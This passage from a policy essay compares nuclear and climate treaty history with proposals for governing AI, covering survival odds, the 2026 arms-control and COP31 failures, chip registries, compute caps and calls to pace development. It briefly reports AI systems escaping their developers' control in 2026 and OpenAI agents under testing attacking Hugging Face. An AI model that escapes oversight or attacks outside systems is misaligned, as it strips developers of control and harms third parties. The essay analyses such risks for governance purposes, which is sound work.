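| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Advantage of the 0.1% estimate |
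|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | n/a |
| 0.5% | 67% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 45% | 2.1 times |
| 2% | 20% | 4.6 times |
| 5% | 1.7% | 56 times |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one. Someone who considered those two lower figures equally likely in 1945 should now give 0.1% a two-thirds chance of being right. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the peace would have to last about 330 years.

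If the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1%, the chance of one in the next 80 years is about 8%, compared with about 55% if the annual risk is 1%. The past 80 years of survival are consistent with either a fairly safe system or one that will probably fail within a lifetime.

People may also underestimate the risk of a war that kills everyone, because nobody would be alive to study the record after one. This probably matters little here, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, who would know that a war had happened.

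### Whether crisis management reduced the risk

The calculation assumes a constant risk, but governments learned from their mistakes. After the Cuban crisis they set up the hotline. The United States fitted coded locks to many of its weapons, so that a single officer or a thief could not set them off. In 1968 it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. After the false alarm of 1979, it built a separate site for testing its warning computers. On this view, the early decades were much more dangerous than the later ones, and deliberate effort contributed a good deal to survival.

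The near misses can support this view too. In each case someone checked the evidence or questioned an order, as a well-designed system should allow. People also feared nuclear war, so they looked for other explanations before acting. Petrov's doubts came from training and judgement as well as luck.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American record and was less reassured. He found that military organisations often hid their errors, and that safety measures could create new dangers. The organisations also repeated mistakes. On 28 October 1962, the day after the B-59 incident, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because a test tape was running. In 1979, test data caused a much larger false alarm in Colorado. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm in June 1980.

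The survival record cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose the yearly risk was 2% for the first 25 years, then fell to 0.2% because governments got better at managing crises. The chance of surviving 80 years would be about 54%. A constant yearly risk of about 0.77% gives the same chance, but makes the risk next year almost four times as high. Only the details of how people and machines behaved can help distinguish the two cases.

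Those details suggest that the risk fell after the 1960s. The reforms removed some known causes of accidents, and the superpowers had no later confrontation as dangerous as the one over Cuba. But none of the reforms could guarantee that an officer would question a false warning on his screen. Arms control also does not explain the whole achievement, because leaders had a strong reason to avoid nuclear war even without treaties.

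### The nuclear regime at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it did not lead to negotiations. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that for the first time since the 1970s there are no treaty limits, no unwritten understandings and no talks on new ones. Some older agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings are still in force, but they do not restrict arsenals.

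Russia offered to keep to the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says the United States did not reply. The United States does not want to accept limits while China builds up its forces, and it insists that China join any new agreement. China replies that the two largest nuclear powers must make substantial cuts first. Russia also wants British and French weapons to count, while France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

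Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in their first three-way summit. Officials had expected little, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The White House said the leaders had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis. Kang notes that the leaders announced no concrete arms control agreement.

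The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference failed in May 2026, the third in a row to do so. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this had never happened before. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the document forward.

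Besides the dispute over Iran, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft no longer mentioned a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or the need to keep humans in control of them. Even if the conference had adopted it, the nuclear powers would therefore have committed to little.

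The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, and inspections do not depend on a review document. Earlier conferences had failed without causing members to leave. The longer-term danger is that countries without the bomb will stop seeing the treaty as a fair exchange. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain if they neglected their own. The next conference is in 2031.

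### The climate regime at the end of 2026

In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. That month it also announced that it would leave the UN climate convention, which no country has ever done. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the United Nations receives formal notice, so the United States was still a party when the annual conference met in Antalya, Turkey, that November. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without another vote.

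The American departure matters for emissions as well as diplomacy. The United States is the second-largest emitter, and NDTV reports that its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall political agreement. Its Turkish and Australian leaders had proposed an "Antalya Pact". Governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but the last draft of the pact did not mention them. It did mention carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing oil and gas. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also describes how the pact failed.

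Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. Writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, they say the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. The Europeans could reply that adopting the text would have weakened the promise made in Dubai. Under consensus rules, either side could block an agreement it considered worse than none.

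Routine work continued at COP31. The conference's leaders counted agreements on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports 46 decisions. One decision settled a long dispute by moving a climate adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. But governments could not agree on how to measure progress towards tripling adaptation finance by 2035, a goal they had set a year earlier.

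The failed pact would not have required any country to cut emissions, so its loss may not matter much by itself. It is more worrying that governments also failed to agree on their programme for faster emissions cuts, on guidance for future national pledges and on reforming how they make decisions. Under the conference's draft rules, those three items pass automatically to the next session, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

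## Which lessons carry over to AI, and whether there is time to use them

Governments and AI companies are proposing to copy parts of the nuclear and climate regimes while both regimes are in trouble. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, almost two-thirds of leaders raised AI in their speeches, according to an internal UN count cited in Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Several wanted a treaty or an agency modelled on an older one. Whether copying a precedent makes sense depends partly on what they expect it to do.

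### Three uses of a precedent

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most obvious way to use that history is as a model, by proposing an AI equivalent of an institution such as the IAEA. This works only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that made the institution succeed.

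A precedent can also serve as a warning, even if the two cases are not very similar. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the secrecy around the American bomb project and found that Soviet spies obtained its key ideas anyway. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrecy may not keep their rivals far behind.

A precedent can also make people take a bolder proposal seriously. In 1946 the US government offered to hand its uranium plants to an international authority. Although the offer failed, it makes international ownership of AI data centres harder to dismiss as something no great power would consider.

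Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. I would treat this conclusion with some caution because she selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, and scholars who thought the comparison worthless were less likely to write such works. She also notes that researchers have shifted their attention from the 1940s to later institutions such as the IAEA, and suggests that the best comparison may change faster than anyone can study it.

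People also use nuclear history to argue for going faster. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks such comparisons are steering American policy in the wrong direction.

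Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Critics reply that AI differs from those risks in important ways, four of which come up repeatedly.

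### Private developers

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned all of them, so two governments could limit them by signing a treaty. Companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. An American president who promised China a limit on AI would need a legal way to make American companies comply.

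This means the most attractive lesson of SALT I, that two leaders can settle the matter between themselves, does not carry over to AI. The climate and ozone treaties are a better guide, because much of the pollution they deal with also comes from private companies, such as electricity producers and the makers of CFCs. Governments bound themselves by treaty and then had to pass domestic laws. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their companies before an accident happens.

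The safety rules for nuclear power stations also carry over fairly well. Some of the studies that Hatz reviews propose requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as reactor operators must. Others propose copying nuclear liability law, which usually makes the operator pay for an accident and carry insurance. A government could adopt all of these rules without waiting for other countries, though it would still have to want to regulate.

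Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The harm from releasing a model is slower and depends on what other people do with it, but the comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power, because one person may still be making a decision that affects millions.

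### A technology with general uses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries civil nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, because the two are partly separable. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without learning to make bomb material. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries meant to keep the two apart, according to Klyman and Piliero. They argue that AI's beneficial and dangerous uses cannot be separated this way, since a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a poison.

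Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and Japan has extracted plutonium for civilian use for decades. But inspectors can at least see whether a country has centrifuges, whereas in AI the useful and dangerous abilities are often in the same model.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a broad limit on AI would sacrifice far more than one on nuclear power, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, because AI could be useful in almost every industry. Climate is again the closer precedent, since fossil fuels were part of nearly every economic activity. It is not an encouraging one, because governments quickly agreed to report their emissions but resisted caps that might slow growth.

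This objection is weaker against narrow limits and rules about conduct than against broad limits. Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which governed how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other without limiting the ships. Because it dealt with behaviour, it did not go out of date when navies bought new ships. It also required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar warnings about AI incidents or large training runs.

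Their other example is weaker. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Sailors could see when a ship sailed too close, but it is much harder to establish who broke into a computer, and it would often be hard to establish how a government was using AI.

### Models that can be copied

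Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI is difficult or impossible to contain because it is essentially software, with no equivalent of the special materials that nuclear inspectors can trace. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can download it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

One of the best features of the INF Treaty was that it destroyed missiles that already existed, which made Europe safer. A treaty could not do the same for published AI models, because they can be copied and nobody can recall the copies. In this respect publishing a model is more like emitting carbon dioxide, because governments can prevent the next release but cannot undo the last one. Rules therefore have to apply before publication, and preferably before training.

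The critics disagree about whether governments can control AI by controlling chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can restrict who trains the most advanced models, because few countries make suitable chips. Kahn and Horowitz doubt that restricting chips can limit AI the way restricting plutonium limits nuclear weapons. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

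Belfield has a good reply to part of this. Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long, the way it could with uranium. Kahn and Horowitz concede that export controls delay competitors for some time. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a temporary advantage is worth building a treaty on. A delay of several years would be valuable mainly if governments used it to agree on something more lasting, rather than to get further ahead.

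### No agreed danger line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could define a nuclear-weapon state by whether it had exploded a device before a certain date. AI Frontiers argues that even one old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. Negotiators therefore have no obvious level of performance at which to set a ban.

They also disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to prevent. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and that the fear of one was distracting people from harms already under way, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. The escapes of 2026 showed that AI systems can get out of their developers' control, but not that the result would be a catastrophe. So Afina and Lewis may still be right about the evidence,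 though it is now harder to call the whole concern hypothetical.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues against comparing AI with a nuclear attack because the comparison could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It argues that a better comparison is nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war.

Without an agreed line, governments cannot ban a defined object, but they can limit something countable that roughly tracks the danger, as the SALT negotiators did. Regulators already use training compute this way, partly because, as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. Governments can also set a provisional target and revise it, as they do in the climate regime. AI rules would need much more frequent revision, because a compute figure goes out of date far faster than a temperature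 goal.

### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely companies deploy their models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example to follow. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

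Belfield offers one of the more detailed versions, an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check whether developers kept them, and help more countries benefit from AI. It would begin with the government institutes that already test new models, which would share their results, agree on common standards, and check whether companies kept their published promises. Inspections of data centres would come last. He expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA got its model agreement for full inspections only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it opened.

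Critics of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA said in 2023 that governments did not agree on the danger, that inspectors could not inspect software, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield answers that tests will show how dangerous the models are, that training requires large and visible equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. Afina and Lewis agree with him about the IAEA's record, calling its inspections extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the 1980s, but they think its methods would not work on AI.

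The larger obstacles are political. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also expected the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. Such an agency could still improve safety testing among its members, but it could not serve the main purpose of inspections, which is to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

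### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to countries without the bomb only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same principle to AI through a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the new agency's standards. Only about one in 400,000 chips is of this kind, so the rule would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

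He proposes to build up to it in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and manufacturers and large buyers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. The registry records who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal.
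4. Members stop selling these chips in large quantities to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

The plan would need active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies dominate the supply chain. This is a strong practical argument for it. But both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas one of the two leading powers would be outside the group that made the rules under this plan.

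Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Belfield replies that existing American export controls deny China the best chips, while his proposed agreement would give it a way to obtain them. That would be an improvement if China could rely on it. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that earlier rules had banned, and less than a year later his government tightened the restrictions again, so Chinese leaders would have good reason to keep investing in their own chips whatever the agreement promised.

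### A framework convention for AI

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the idea to the climate convention and reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common legal framework. Balakrishnan thought it was "too late to call for a halt" because the superpowers are rivals and companies have money at stake.

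In CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he describes the lack of trust between countries as a basic obstacle to a convention and proposes starting with scientific cooperation. Governments would develop comparable tests for AI systems and ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders.

The climate precedent suggests that governments could agree on a framework convention on AI fairly soon, because it would commit them to little. Binding limits might then take years to follow. The first caps on emissions came more than five years after the climate convention and took another seven years to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention is already a framework of this kind, and more than two years after its adoption it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. If governments do write a UN convention on AI, they should include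 a voting rule in the treaty. Climate negotiators left that question for later and have needed consensus ever since.

Other governments want measures short of a new treaty. In a declaration led by Finland and Norway, more than 30 countries asked governments to build on existing UN work and explore whether a new institution is needed, according to Regroup Playbook. Britain proposed global principles, and Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reports.

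Regroup Playbook prefers civil aviation as a model, and Kahn and Horowitz also recommend it. At a conference in Chicago in late 1944, the United States and Britain could not agree on who should control air routes and fares, so they left this to later deals between pairs of countries. Technical committees at the conference agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting UN agency opened in April 1947. Aviation also investigates accidents separately from deciding who should pay, so pilots and manufacturers can report mistakes without fearing that a court will use the report against them.

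The aviation model suits a technology that private companies develop and sell everywhere, and it would be a good basis for shared safety tests and incident reports. But airlines and governments all wanted fewer crashes, and common standards helped the industry grow, so aviation does not show how to persuade a rival to give up an advantage. That makes it little help in setting limits on the most powerful AI systems.

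### Comparing the clocks

The usual measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. The table shows how much task length would grow, at three rates, in the time each of four earlier negotiations took.

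| Process | Time taken | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the accident conventions | 5 months | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Cuban missile crisis to the hotline agreement | 8 months | 6.3 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| SALT I talks | 2½ years | 1,000 times | 180 times | 20 times |
| Creation of the IPCC to the climate convention | 3½ years | 16,000 times | 1,400 times | 64 times |

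Suppose a model can complete a task that takes a person two working days, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. The eight months from the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline agreement would allow two doublings, after which a model could complete a task that takes a person eight working days. The three and a half years from the IPCC's creation to the climate convention would allow about ten and a half doublings, after which a model could complete a task that takes a person more than a decade. If the length doubled every seven months instead, a model could complete a task of about half a working year by the end of those three and a half years.

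These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. The tests mostly involve well-defined software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time cannot replace an employee. The trend could also slow if companies run short of money or electricity, or speed up if AI takes over more of AI research. But even at the slowest of the three speeds, AI systems would change greatly during a negotiation as long as SALT I.

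Forecasts of when AI will match people in most kinds of work differ by decades. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median year of 2050, assuming such systems arrive this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

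If AI followed the nuclear timetable, starting from the Bletchley summit in 2023, the first partial limit would come in 2041 and a limit on the two main rivals in 2050. On Kyoto's timetable, governments would agree on caps in 2032 and bring them into force in 2040. The median expert's forecast leaves time for most of these steps. The Metaculus forecast leaves time only for agreements like the quick ones of the past, which dealt with communication and reporting, unless governments move much faster than they did on nuclear weapons and climate.

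Governments might regulate chips and data centres, which change more slowly than AI models do. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take a year. A chip registry designed today would probably still make sense in 2029, while a list of dangerous model abilities might need revision within months. Slow negotiations are therefore less of a problem for rules about chips and data centres than for rules about what models can do.

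### Agreeing rules before the technology matures

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma governments face with new technology. They can easily change it early on, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative to get governments, AI companies and security experts to act during that early period, before today's choices constrain later ones.

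States have sometimes banned weapons before they came into regular use. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there, and a 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people before armies came to rely on them. Such bans are easy to agree on because nobody has to give up much, so they tend to cover weapons that few governments badly wanted. But companies and governments want more capable AI and have already spent enormous sums on it. An early ban is most plausible for something neither side would want, such as a system that copies itself without permission.

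Governments could also agree now on what they will do if later tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Nobody would have to give anything up when signing, and people who disagree about the risk could accept the same test. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul said they would work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. The idea is still sound, but that summit ended in February 2025 without any agreed thresholds, even though thresholds would not have restricted anyone immediately.

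### Agreements among a few states

Three governments finished the text of the partial test ban in ten days, and two negotiated the INF Treaty. A small group negotiating AI rules could consist of the United States and China, the five places that dominate the chip supply, or a coalition of other countries.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr favour a coalition of India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union, according to PYMNTS. These countries could bar AI products from their markets unless the developer had tested them before release and allowed independent audits. The coalition could present its terms at a summit in Geneva in June 2027. The ozone treaty is a good precedent, because it used market access in much the same way.

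It would work only if these markets were large enough that companies preferred to comply. It would also cover products for sale more easily than systems that a company uses internally or an army builds for itself. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

Balakrishnan told the United Nations that any lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake. Hatz reports a similar criticism of proposed clubs of advanced states, that they could divide the world as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The test ban suggests a partial answer, because the countries that signed it later had no part in writing it but got a treaty much sooner than if a hundred countries had negotiated it.

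### A five-year limit with conditions set later

The ozone and climate treaties began with research and reports and left limits for later. Finke would set limits first, because AI develops too quickly to delay them. He assumes that NATO's members and China agree on a maximum amount of compute for training a model. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, disastrous misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not accept the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

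The main attraction is that governments would not have to settle in advance what counts as safe AI. Finke considers several preset conditions for ending the limit and finds problems with all of them. If the limit ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. If an expert council decided, governments might refuse to be bound by its judgement. A condition that required a joint global AI project would let any indispensable member delay the decision.

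A country could leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Most treaties require longer notice, but Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might be able to build a large data centre in that time. With this notice period, a member could be free of the limit after about one more doubling of task length. Finke would leave the clause out if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

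Arms control offers mixed precedents for a temporary limit. SALT I's five-year freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977, but both superpowers kept to it while they negotiated the next treaty. New START expired in 2026 with nothing to replace it. An expiry date makes governments revisit the limit, but it also lets an unwilling government end it by doing nothing. Finke concedes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand.

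A fixed cap would also weaken every year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then after five years a developer could build, within the cap, a model that would have needed about 180 times as much compute at the start. Improvement might slow under the cap, because researchers use large training runs to test new methods. Finke accepts that his cap would not stop progress. Holding capabilities roughly constant would require a falling cap, which governments would probably find much harder to accept than a fixed one.

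### Calls to slow development

Slowing AI would give every other measure more time. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, a three-and-a-half-year negotiation would span about five doublings instead of ten. Negotiating twice as fast would have the same effect, but nothing in the climate record suggests that diplomats can do that.

Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026, according to Regroup Playbook. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause.

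On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would admit them too. Coordinating pace is harder, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law unless a government allows it.

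*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban without waiting for another warning. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes world leaders' calls for pacing but says the situation now requires practical solutions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace, representing humanity and independent of governments and AI companies. An assembly might be fairer than leaving the choice to a few executives, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions.

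The US government has refused to slow down. By 14 September Trump had answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with the companies, he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His main reason is the race with China. The race models partly support this reason, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead.

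But the United States has some time before that happens. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. A pause that used up most of that lead would last about as long as governments needed for the accident conventions or the hotline. That might be enough for a similar agreement on AI, if both governments began with a draft and wanted to finish it. A longer slowdown would need China's consent and a way to verify that both sides were complying, which the employees' letter asked Washington to help develop.
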